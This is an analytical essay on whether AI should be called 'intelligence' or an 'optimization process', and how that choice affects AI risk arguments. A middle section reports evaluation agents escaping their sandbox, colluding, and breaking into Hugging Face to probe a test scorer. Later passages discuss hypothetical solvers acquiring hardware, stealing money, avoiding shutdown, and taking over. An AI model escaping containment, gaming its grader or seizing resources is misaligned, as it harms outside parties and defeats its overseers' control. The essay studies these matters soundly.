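Demirer and colleagues found that tools that complete a programmer's typing raised the number of commits, the batches in which developers save code changes, by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. For the later stages, an article on the study from the business school MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the study found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

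They explain this by human bottlenecks. Somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, fit it into the rest of the program and judge whether it is ready, and faster writing doesn't speed up those steps. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one alone is useless. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort. If the two start out equally important, the standard formula with this elasticity is:

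output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

Each input is measured relative to its starting level. If the AI input rises by 180%, to 2.8 times its starting level, while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI could raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the example shows how a very large gain at one stage can lead to a much smaller gain in final output.

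A coding tool can select good changes that have little effect because the people around it can't use them fast enough. Deep Blue with nobody making its moves was an extreme case of this. The comparison between 180% and 30% is imperfect, however, because counting commits doesn't measure how good the work is. If many of the extra commits were trivial, or fixed the tool's own mistakes, then part of the gap comes from overestimating how good the tool's choices were. The gap also depends on what is counted. LeadDev's trade-press article *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) compares a 741% rise in the amount of code written with a 20% rise in releases.

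Judging these tools by their effects also means choosing which effect to measure. They look very powerful when measured by commits, modest by releases, and useless by total app use. Total app use is a harsh test, because people have limited time and a better app may only take users from an older one. A small effect today is also weak evidence of a small effect later. If companies let agents check and release code themselves, the same model could have a much larger effect without making better choices. It would then have gained power without gaining intelligence, and the tool would have become more like an agent.

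### Agents that went outside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could really do. In its technical report, OpenAI states that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the evaluation. OpenAI calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

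METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way.

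Hugging Face's own investigators attributed a different goal to the agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the attacker was probably looking for material such as reference solutions. The only customer content it reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to cybersecurity tests. The disagreement over the goal is an example of the granularity problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raised about the mouse and its cheese. Both goals fit a broader aim of passing the test, but different measures might have prevented the attack depending on which goal the agents had. Telling them exactly how the scorer worked would have removed the motive that METR describes, but it would not have stopped agents that were looking for solutions.

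METR's account probably deserves more weight on this point because its investigators could read the agents' messages and written reasoning. But they warn that their data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that they had so much to analyze that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR found that some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to produce information for the others, so they weren't each simply trying to pass their own test. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The effect belongs to the group, as with the economy that builds a nuclear power plant. "Optimization process" describes the 1,200 agents rather well, but with "intelligence" it is hard to say whose intelligence is meant.

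The incident also bears on Dmytry's claim in the 2012 thread that practical AI systems optimize something within themselves, not outside. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, he argued that their goals are defined on internal representations, so a machine told to make paperclips could satisfy its goal by altering the part of itself that counts them. The commenter cousin_it replied that an AI with an accurate enough internal map can use the map to check what each action would lead to, and that the AI affects the world as soon as it picks an action and outputs it.

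Dmytry was partly right about the target. If METR's reading is correct, the agents were not particularly trying to change anything at Hugging Face. They were after a score, which is more like the reading on a gauge than the thing the gauge is supposed to measure. But the scorer was outside the agents, and their attempts to understand it led them into another company's computers. Dmytry had mentioned that a machine might feed false inputs to its own senses, and it would have to act on its surroundings to do that. His claim is therefore little comfort even where it describes the goal correctly, because a system can do damage in the outside world without being given a goal about it.

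The grading may have encouraged this. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, summarizing a *Fortune* article, reports an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what the agents did. The test's preference ordering also didn't include harm to outsiders, so a measure of optimization power based on that ordering would leave out the break-in, just as such a measure leaves out the flood caused by the machine that puts out a candle.

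OpenAI later built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did. That is encouraging, but Astra may behave differently in situations unlike those in the evaluation. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that an agent using an unidentified research model escaped from its test environment as late as September. No court has yet tested the allegation.

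The agents' written reasoning is closer to a system's internal workings than a game score or a count of releases, but it is still model output. An agent that compared plans by their chance of a passing score might have written the same messages as one that had merely learned in training to keep trying whatever had worked before. The same uncertainty applies to Astra's moves and to the coding tools, because none of these observations shows by itself which computation the system ran. METR worked mainly from messages and transcripts. To identify the computation, it would have needed to record and change the models' activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

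## What the two words suggest to readers

Most people learn about AI systems from other people's descriptions, and calling a system an "intelligence" may raise different expectations from calling it an "optimization process". People on each side of the dispute have complained that the other side's term has unwanted connotations. A few researchers have run experiments to test whether this kind of wording changes what readers think.

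### What people hear in "intelligence"

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in detail against the word "intelligence". Their section "Intelligence and Optimization" cites psychologists' studies of what laypeople mean by it. People expect somebody intelligent to be clever and good with words, but also careful, energetic and socially competent, and they do not expect dishonesty or unreliability. The associations vary between cultures. Chinese people, for example, tend to include modesty and perseverance, while Africans tend to emphasize social abilities.

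Nearly all of these traits are good ones. Muehlhauser and Helm think this is partly due to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by how we feel about them. People like intelligence, so they assume that someone with more of it also has more of other good qualities. If they assume the same of machines, "it is far more intelligent than we are" will sound like a reason to trust one. Muehlhauser and Helm cite an AI researcher, J. Storrs Hall, who argued this way when he suggested that machines might be more moral than people. Part of his evidence was that criminality and IQ are negatively correlated in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that the correlation may come from human brains and societies, and that IQ has little to do with machine intelligence.

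They therefore write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence", meaning a machine that is very capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. Such a machine need not be honest, modest, open to moral argument, or even conscious.

Muehlhauser and Helm changed the word much more than the concept. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence, and both define the ability by quality of choice. They reject Legg's formula, however, partly because its agents pursue only reward and so may be unable to have goals about the state of the world. They also call the ability "optimization power", which readers could confuse with Yudkowsky's different measure of the same name, which is based on counting outcomes.

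Yudkowsky has complained that "intelligence" also makes people think of book learning. They may picture a poor professor with a high IQ and forget that a rich executive's social skills come from the brain too. Someone with this picture will not see why a very intelligent machine should worry anybody.

Other critics dislike the word because they think it makes machines seem more capable than they are. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, cite Emily Tucker, the head of a privacy research centre at Georgetown Law, who announced in 2022 that she would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Inie and colleagues use "probabilistic automation" because they find discussions clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. They also warn that a system's success at one task can lead people to trust it with another. Glessmer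 (2026), summarizing a later paper by Inie and others, gives the example of someone who takes health advice from a program because it writes well. That paper advises writers to describe an algorithm performing operations instead of a machine thinking.

Tucker's worry is compatible with Muehlhauser and Helm's, since the same person may overrate what a chatbot can do today and also assume that a far more capable machine would be kind. But a term that corrects one mistake may encourage the other. Readers may not expect danger from something called "probabilistic automation", and calling a chatbot a "superoptimizer" is unlikely to stop them from overrating it.

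### Tasks that stop counting

Some supporters of "optimization process" made the more practical complaint that people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, which makes the word "intelligence" useless for tracking progress. One gave chess and factoring large numbers as examples, and claimed that people 150 years ago would have considered factoring the pinnacle of intelligence. Another commenter objected that mathematicians had already had calculus for well over a century by then, and that anyone could explain in five minutes how to factor a number. The first replied that most people today would still be impressed by somebody who could factor 9,991 (97 × 103).

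A third commenter thought the cause was psychological. On this account, people call something intelligent when it triggers a built-in detector for living agents, and the detector stops responding once they understand how the thing works. In much the same way, people stopped believing in wind spirits when they learned how weather works. If this is correct, no machine that people fully understand will seem intelligent to them, however much it can do.

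It is reasonable to distrust a word whose meaning shifts like this, especially when asking what a machine could do to the world. But some of the shifting is justified. People who are good at chess usually have other mental abilities too, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can have the skill without the rest, so it was right to drop chess as a test of general ability. The complaint also applies only to the everyday sense of "intelligence". Legg and Hutter's formula does not change when a machine masters a game, so anyone who adopts a definition like theirs can keep the word.

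### What people hear in "optimization"

Muehlhauser and Helm's term has associations of its own. In the 2012 exchange Dmytry complained that "optimization" made him think of brute-force trial and strong effects on the environment, but he also thought it sounded too favourable. "Optimal" is a positive word, he wrote, and suggests something is being improved for a purpose, whereas an intelligent system's goals might be even less productive than covering the universe in paperclips. "Optimization process" would remind few people of the many intelligent people who, he pointed out, devote their intelligence to something silly, such as a theory about a dragon in the garage that nobody could ever disprove.

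Dmytry thought "optimization" sounds like praise, much as Muehlhauser and Helm thought "intelligence" does. He also made the opposite objection, that talk of powerful optimization processes acting on the world leaves out all the AI systems with simple, harmless goals, which he considered more probable and immensely useful. The remaining systems, he said, have more in common with grey goo (imagined microscopic machines that copy themselves without limit) than with anything people normally call intelligent.

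"Optimizer" may also suggest something that never has enough. Muehlhauser and Helm write that a paperclip machine's optimization power gives no reason to expect it to one day feel it has made enough paperclips. This is true if its goal is to make as many as possible, but then it continues because of that goal. An equally capable machine with the goal of making exactly a hundred would not have the same reason to make more. A thermostat also counts as an optimizer by its effects, and it switches the heating off when the room is warm.

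### The charge of assuming the conclusion

Will_Newsome objected in 2012 that "a really powerful optimization process" was already a conclusion, and that nobody had argued for it. He compared it to a debate about whether the Moon is made of Gouda, in which somebody proposes replacing the word "Moon", because it is too vague, with "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". Everybody agrees that the Moon is a giant ball in the heavens, but they disagree about whether it is made of Gouda.

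Another participant replied that the same complaint applied at least as well to "artificial intelligence". If "intelligence" makes people think of something like a human being, it carries more assumptions than "optimization process" does, because the newer term covers both humanlike and unhumanlike systems. Will_Newsome answered that "artificial" marks a technical difference between how humans and machines solve problems, which anyone can demonstrate. He thought the new terms were meant to mark a moral difference, and that the case for this was much less clear.

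Somebody then asked whether "really powerful optimization process" marked any difference, since humans are powerful optimization processes too. He conceded that it did so only for readers who already knew the arguments of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He still worried that replacing "AI" with this phrase might look to an impartial outsider like a sneaky attempt to shift the burden of proof, although he admitted that he knew the arguments too well to judge and that his fear might be excessive.

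This charge fails against Yudkowsky's definition. The definition covers natural selection, a thermostat and a person tidying a room, so calling something an optimization process does not imply that it is dangerous. Dmytry jokingly proposed saying "scary AI" and agreeing that it is, by definition, scary. The other participant preferred "optimizer" because he wanted a word that also covered things that weren't scary or weren't artificial.

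The charge is stronger against a writer who changes terms partway through an argument. A linear-program solver chooses well without pushing its surroundings in any direction. If a writer establishes that future machines will choose extremely well and then calls them powerful optimization processes, readers may conclude, without being given a reason, that the machines will also push the world towards something.

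Some philosophers who believe in objective moral truths have a similar complaint. They think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize those truths and act on them. Their argument depends on the being's ability to reason about what is worth doing, and describing it as a mechanical search for paperclips leaves that ability out. They could fairly object that this changes the question. But the word "intelligence" can favour their side just as unfairly, if listeners agree only because it suggests wisdom. Neither term settles whether a machine that is very good at choosing actions would also choose good goals.

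### A term meant to cover everything

In 2025, a participant in an online discussion of AI risk suggested replacing both terms with "outcome influencing system", meaning any system that uses its capabilities to influence reality according to its preferences. This includes people and organizations as well as machines, so one can discuss a dangerous AI and the company that might build it in the same terms.

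The proposal replaces "intelligence" with capabilities, which consist of skills, knowledge and access to resources. This separates things that Yudkowsky's measure combined. A man who loses his limbs loses resources, and a computer buried on the moon may lack them too, but both keep their skills. The proposer also wanted to make it obvious that money and hardware can compound just as skill can, because they help a system acquire more of each.

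The term covers even Filan's bottle cap. The proposer found this breadth a little frustrating but preferred to include many systems first and distinguish between them afterwards. The cap, for example, can be set apart by its very fragile capabilities, since it can't screw itself back on. Proving that a machine isn't really an optimizer would also be little comfort if the machine were dangerous enough.

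That last point is a good one, but the definition requires preferences, so to include the bottle cap, the proposer has to say that the cap in some sense wants to keep the water in. Yudkowsky introduced "optimization process" to avoid this sort of talk. A reader who hears that a system has preferences will probably imagine a person, so the new term may only replace one misleading association with another.

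### Experiments on wording

These claims about what readers hear are psychological, and several groups have tested similar claims. Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, compared different names for systems that make or support decisions. Their first study had 397 participants and tested ten terms, including the three in the title. The second had 622 participants and compared six terms with a human manager. The term affected what people thought a system was like, such as how complex it was, and how they judged its use, such as how much they trusted it.

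*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Kausel, Chacón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also act differently depending on the term used. The researchers asked participants to predict stock prices or judge romantic attraction, with advice from a source described as an "algorithm", a "chatbot" or something else. In the first study, 115 people said which adviser they preferred. In the second, the researchers measured how far 568 people moved their initial estimates towards the advice. In both kinds of task, people preferred the "algorithm" to the "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely. "Chatbot" is the more humanlike of the two terms, so a humanlike name does not always increase trust.

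Inie and colleagues tested whole descriptions with 954 participants. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each product. Participants saw one product in each pair described in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms, and said which they would trust more. The humanlike wording came in four kinds. One kind, to which "intelligence" belongs, presented the product as something that thinks, with verbs such as "know", "believe" and "decide". Another presented it as an agent that acts, with verbs such as "monitor" and "choose". The third used biological metaphors, and the fourth used verbs of communication.

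The effect of the wording can be worked out from the counts for three of the pairs in the first of two studies, when participants chose for themselves:

| Pair | Kind of humanlike wording | Share choosing the first product when its description was humanlike | Share when its description was plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Thinks | 74% | 58% |
| Personal assistants | Thinks | 61% | 50% |
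| Self-driving vehicles | Acts | 57% | 54% |

For the two pairs with "thinking" words, people chose the humanlike description 363 times out of 642, or 56.5%. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a thousand times. But most people preferred the first recommendation system under either description, so the product mattered as well as the wording. The second study moved each kind of wording to different products. Overall, Inie and colleagues found that people were no more likely to trust humanlike descriptions, and that the combination of product and wording seemed to matter more than humanlike wording in general. The results provide some evidence that "thinking" words can increase trust in particular products, but not that they do so reliably.

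*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the worries about AI risk. It analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, surveyed before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, in either humanlike or plain wording. For example, one humanlike text said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version mentioned only the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI.

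Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results were ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. The warnings clearly changed some opinions. The factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and about 37 for less confidence in safety testing. But with the two technologies combined, the results on 12 of the 13 measures favoured no difference between humanlike and plain wording. The result on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

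One of the 12 measures was agreement that people might lose control of AI, for instance by becoming unable to switch it off. The result on this measure is some direct evidence that wording doesn't affect fear of AI, but it has three weaknesses. For language models alone, the result was inconclusive. Even the catastrophic articles, which were about such dangers, did not clearly change this measure, so it may be hard to shift with any short text. The plain versions also did not avoid the word at issue, since at least one of them still referred to "today's AI boom", and the survey questions asked about "AI" throughout.

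None of these experiments tested "optimization process", "optimizer" or "superoptimizer". They also mostly measured trust and opinions about present-day technology, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm worried that people would expect a very capable machine to be honest and modest. The psychological studies Muehlhauser and Helm cite are about what people expect of intelligent humans. To test their claim, one could give two groups the same description of a powerful machine, call it a "superintelligence" for one group and a "superoptimizer" for the other, and ask how likely it would be to deceive its makers. For now, their claim remains plausible but unproven, as does Will_Newsome's claim that the newer term would strike outsiders as a trick.

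### Official wording

Lawmakers also have to choose words, but they can define them to override what readers would otherwise assume. The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The definition covers both how a system works, since it must infer, and what its outputs can do to the world. The word "can" makes the second condition fairly easy to meet, because a move chosen by Deep Blue can influence a game even if nobody plays it.

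In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on this definition. They exclude some systems used for mathematical optimization, including those that only speed up or approximate well-established optimization methods. The Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines also exclude programs based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules. Deep Blue worked in much this way, so it would probably not count as an AI system under European law. Here "optimization" means routine mathematics that regulators need not worry about, which is nearly the opposite of what the word suggests in discussions of AI risk.

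Diplomats may instead agree on an arrangement and give it different names. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the two governments announced talks on the risks and benefits of the technology, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Washington called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, a Greek report based on the White House's announcement, states that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" or "SI", although the spokesman's name for the talks includes neither term.

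The American name, "SI" for super intelligence, seems to reflect a preference for the phrase rather than a claim that machines have passed a threshold. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) describes "SI" as the Trump administration's preferred term. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "new dialogue with China on SI", though the Russian outlet used "AI" in its headline. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, explains super intelligence as what people commonly call AI, and describes Hugging Face as an "SI platform". In the literature on AI risk, a superintelligence is a machine much smarter than the smartest human. A reader who knows that meaning could conclude from VOA's article that such machines already exist and that Hugging Face hosts them.

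The name does not specify which incidents the two governments will report to each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one incident likely to prompt a report would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both men describe events in the outside world, which officials could recognize without agreeing on whether the system responsible was intelligent.

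## Which AI risk arguments depend on the definition

Officials can report that a hospital has shut down without agreeing on whether the system responsible was intelligent. Predicting such a disaster depends more on the definition, because writers usually infer it from what future machines will be able to do. If "intelligent" or "optimizer" changes meaning partway through the argument, the conclusion may not follow even though every step sounds right. One way to check is to use one definition throughout and see which premises still have support.

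### Orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It concerns only what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that a dangerous machine is likely. In arguments about risk, it answers people who expect a very intelligent machine to be good automatically.

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if intelligence means how well a system chooses by its own criterion. A program that can work out how to produce the most paperclips has to know about steel, factories and human behaviour, and it would need much the same knowledge to produce the most stamps. A programmer could change what it counts and leave nearly everything else alone. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to be stupid, which would not stay capable for long.

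For the orthogonality thesis, it matters that a system is judged by its own goal. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent by the rewards its environment sends, so a machine that ignored those rewards because they weren't paperclips would get a low score, however good it was at making paperclips. Under that formula, high intelligence isn't compatible with every goal. Legg and Hutter treat each goal as part of a different environment, but then the thesis means only that a single agent could do well in many environments.

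The thesis also fails, though less seriously, if the level of ability means bits of optimization power. An agent that wants nothing to change can't score highly in a world that would stay much the same without it. But the goals that worry people, such as turning most of the Earth into paperclips, are very unlikely to be achieved by default, so a system that achieved one would score highly.

Definitions of intelligence by internal process have mixed implications for the orthogonality thesis. A philosopher may hold that intelligence includes reasoning correctly about what is worth doing, and so deny that a flawless paperclip machine is intelligent. That view is consistent, but it doesn't make anyone safer, because it doesn't change what the machine can do. If intelligence is instead a search for a represented objective, the thesis is easy to believe of a program whose objective is written in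 a few separate lines of code. In a trained network, goals and methods may be harder to separate. The Sokoban network preferred short routes because of how its search ran, so nobody could have removed that preference by editing a score. This doesn't refute the thesis as a claim about possible machines, but it makes giving a trained system an arbitrary goal harder.

### Instrumental convergence

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom also argues that capable systems with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

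Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips a day and has ten days. If it starts at once, it will make 1,000. If it spends four days building a copy of itself and then runs both machines for six days, it will make 1,200. The arithmetic is the same for a machine that makes stamps, so two machines with unrelated goals have the same reason to build a copy first. With only five days, building a copy first would yield 200 instead of 500, so neither machine would have a reason to do it.

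The argument has three main premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects their consequences to score. This requires high quality of choice.
2. The consequences it scores are states of the outside world, and more resources would improve them. This requires a preference ordering over what happens in the environment, as in a definition by effects.
3. The system can recognize ways of getting resources and has some means of using them. This requires high quality of choice in the real world, not just on a set problem.

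A definition by effects doesn't supply all of this. A thermostat pushes a room towards a target temperature, but it doesn't order extra fuel in case of a cold winter. Choosing well isn't enough either. A linear-program solver may choose better production plans than any manager, but its objective is a formula about tables and chairs. A bigger computer would let it finish sooner without improving the result. Requiring an internal search wouldn't rule out the solver, because it has one.

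So the argument still holds under a definition by quality of choice, but it needs a separate premise, with its own support, that the system has a goal about the outside world. In the 2012 thread, Dmytry doubted that this premise would have much support. He thought goals about the outside world were enormously difficult to define for a system that builds its own model of that world. A programmer who wanted more paperclips would have to find whatever represented paperclips in a model that no programmer had written.

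This is a good reason to doubt that programmers will write such goals by hand, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines will have them, because training can produce a goal that nobody defined, such as reaching red things. Resources in the outside world can also be useful for a goal that isn't about the world at large, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a test score.

### Tools that become agents

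If the danger comes from goals about the world, one could try to build only tools, meaning software that solves the problems people set it and does nothing else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this might not be safe. *Two senses of “optimizer”* quotes the passage, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A user gives the software a problem and a standard of success, such as a high probability of finding a satisfactory solution in the time allowed.
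2. If the software is sophisticated enough, it may plan its own search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources.
3. While looking for a plan that meets the standard, it may stumble on an unorthodox one that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

Joar Skalse objected that the passage starts with a system that solves a computational problem and ends with one that optimizes the world, without explaining the change. The standard of success concerns the quality of choices, and planning a search happens inside the system, but removing the people who might interrupt the search affects the environment. The passage seems to depend on the assumption that a solver can start steering the world if it becomes powerful enough. Skalse had seen no good argument for this assumption and couldn't think of one.

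Dmytry had noticed the same shift seven years earlier, when he complained that people moved from discussing a program that improves a simulated wing to discussing a machine that improves real ones. Every candidate the program considers is a shape, so speeding up the program will produce a better shape but never a proposal to buy a wind tunnel. To improve a real wing, a machine would need four things, each a separate piece of engineering: a model of the world, a way to tie the model's symbols to things outside it, a search within the model, and a way to get the wing built.

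Some of Skalse's commenters tried to supply the missing step. The commenter who pointed out that every solver runs on a physical computer thought no step was missing. Skalse found this view often misleading and thought people should examine how much the boundary between computer and world leaks in each case. The commenter replied that it always leaks a little.

Another commenter's answer to this seems the best. Every computer changes its environment, if only by warming the room, but it optimizes the environment only if it systematically brings about a particular state of it. A program that looks for the shortest route through a given list of cities gets all its feedback from inside the computer, so moving the real cities would not improve its result. A leak would let the program affect the outside world, but those effects would not necessarily serve its objective.

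Bostrom's defenders made a stronger case when they described where the feedback might come from. One commenter suggested that a solver could get its answer sooner by having extra hardware delivered. To pay for it, the solver would choose a program that makes the computer's circuits emit radio waves, reaches a nearby wireless router and steals the money online. Skalse answered that a superintelligent AI may contain an optimization algorithm that is not itself superintelligent and can't consult the AI's model of the world. The commenter replied that the chosen program might build its own model, using the hardware as a crude sensor. This is conceivable, but the solver would have to predict all of it to prefer that program, which would require already knowing a great deal about the outside world.

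Training is a more realistic way for a network that searches to become one that steers. Another commenter suggested that people might have misjudged such a network from the start, so that the change was only apparent. A network powerful enough to understand the outside world might look like a limited problem-solver in its training simulation and then pursue its own objective elsewhere. The commenter admitted that it was hard to see how such a transition would happen in practice. Skalse replied that he hadn't argued that it couldn't happen, but wanted people to stop switching between the two meanings without noticing.

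Someone else cited evolution, which ran as usual until one of its products, humans, suddenly reached the moon. Skalse answered that evolution selects organisms for how well they affect their environment, not for how well they solve computational problems, so it is unclear what their success implies about systems that solve such problems. Likewise, trainers have much more reason to expect a network to learn to produce effects on its environment if they reward it for those effects than if they reward it only for correct answers to fixed problems.

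One commenter thought that even this might not be safe. He suggested that a program that learns by predicting hidden parts of a fixed set of data might, if it learned enough, infer that it was a program running on a computer and that its own operation might alter the data, perhaps through stray radio signals. If it used certain shortcuts to make predictions, it might then start choosing predictions for their effects. He wasn't very confident of this, and the worry is weaker for a fixed set of data, because choosing a prediction for its effect doesn't make it more accurate if the data don't respond. The worry is better founded for a system such as a traffic forecast that drivers read, because predicting a jam on one road can change where the jams are.

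Another argument is that users would want a tool to understand medicine, money and people's reactions, because a program asked for a cure for cancer might otherwise find one that is agonizing, absurdly expensive or bad for the patient's intelligence. A program that understands all that could also work out that nobody will be cured if somebody switches it off five minutes before it finishes. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system for producing plans would behave like one that optimizes its environment, and thought this was consistent with everything he had said. He was less sure that such a system would regard itself as part of the world, and suspected that one that didn't might be easier to build.

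Other writers expect ability and agency to stay separate. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) suggests that humans became more able to choose their own goals as they became more intelligent, but that the two need not go together in machines. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems. It criticizes much of the safety literature for assuming that machines modify themselves while in use, when AI developers typically keep learning and use separate. Both describe an option that developers have, so they offer no reassurance once a developer gives a model tools and tells it to act.

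If intelligence means quality of choice throughout the argument, Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. It does follow if one adds that the software's options include actions outside the computer, that its standard of success favours some of those actions, and that something will carry out the plan it selects. Whether these added premises are true depends on how people build and use the software, and making it more powerful doesn't make them true. For a coding agent with internet access, the first and last are true by design.

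### Intelligence explosion

An AI that is good at designing AI might design a better one, which might design a better one still. Writers call the result an intelligence explosion. The process depends on skill at AI research. Superhuman skill at chess wouldn't start it, since a chess program's good moves don't improve chess programs unless somebody uses them for that purpose.

Feedback alone isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because each round might help less than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to an AI's research skill. If each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each instead adds one and a half times as much, the tenth alone will add about 384. The argument therefore has three premises: the system chooses AI designs well, better designs lead to large enough further improvements, and somebody or something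 turns each design into a working system. The first premise is about how well the system chooses, and the third is about effects, because a design improves nothing until it is built.

The definition can also change what has to improve. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008 ("foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in ability). Near the beginning, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. None of the tools has to be intelligent, but under a definition by effects, the company as a whole is the optimization process that improves itself.

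Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without taking over anything. Hanson attributed this to most tools depending on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

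Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see that AIs had a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. The two do seem to differ in a relevant way, because Engelbart's tools sped up writing and communication but people still had to do the research. They remained a bottleneck, as they do with coding tools. An AI that could do every step of the research itself would remove that bottleneck, although it would still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

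The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect limits of this sort to last. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also think that most of AI's benefits and risks come from deployment, so society can shape them even if AI improves itself.

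AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems quickly take over AI research. One disagreement is about why self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that mistakes on real roads are dangerous. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from machines learning inefficiently from data, which may improve. It also argues that slow adoption elsewhere would hardly affect an intelligence explosion inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated and very good at using AI.

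Part of this dispute disappears if both sides use the same definition. Skill at AI research could rise very fast inside a company while the effects on everybody else lagged behind. AI Futures Project would then be right about quality of choice, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about effects. But AI Futures Project adds that a company with a superintelligence could use it to remove the other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That argument depends on intelligence giving its owner, or the machine itself, power over other people, rather than on machines improving machines.

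### Takeover and the step from intelligence to power

The argument that AI could take control from humanity also starts with ability:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at choosing actions. This is a claim about quality of choice.
2. Systems that choose much better will gain much more power. This connects quality of choice with effects.
3. At least one of them will use its power in a way people don't want, and they won't be able to stop it. This is a claim about effects, and about goals.

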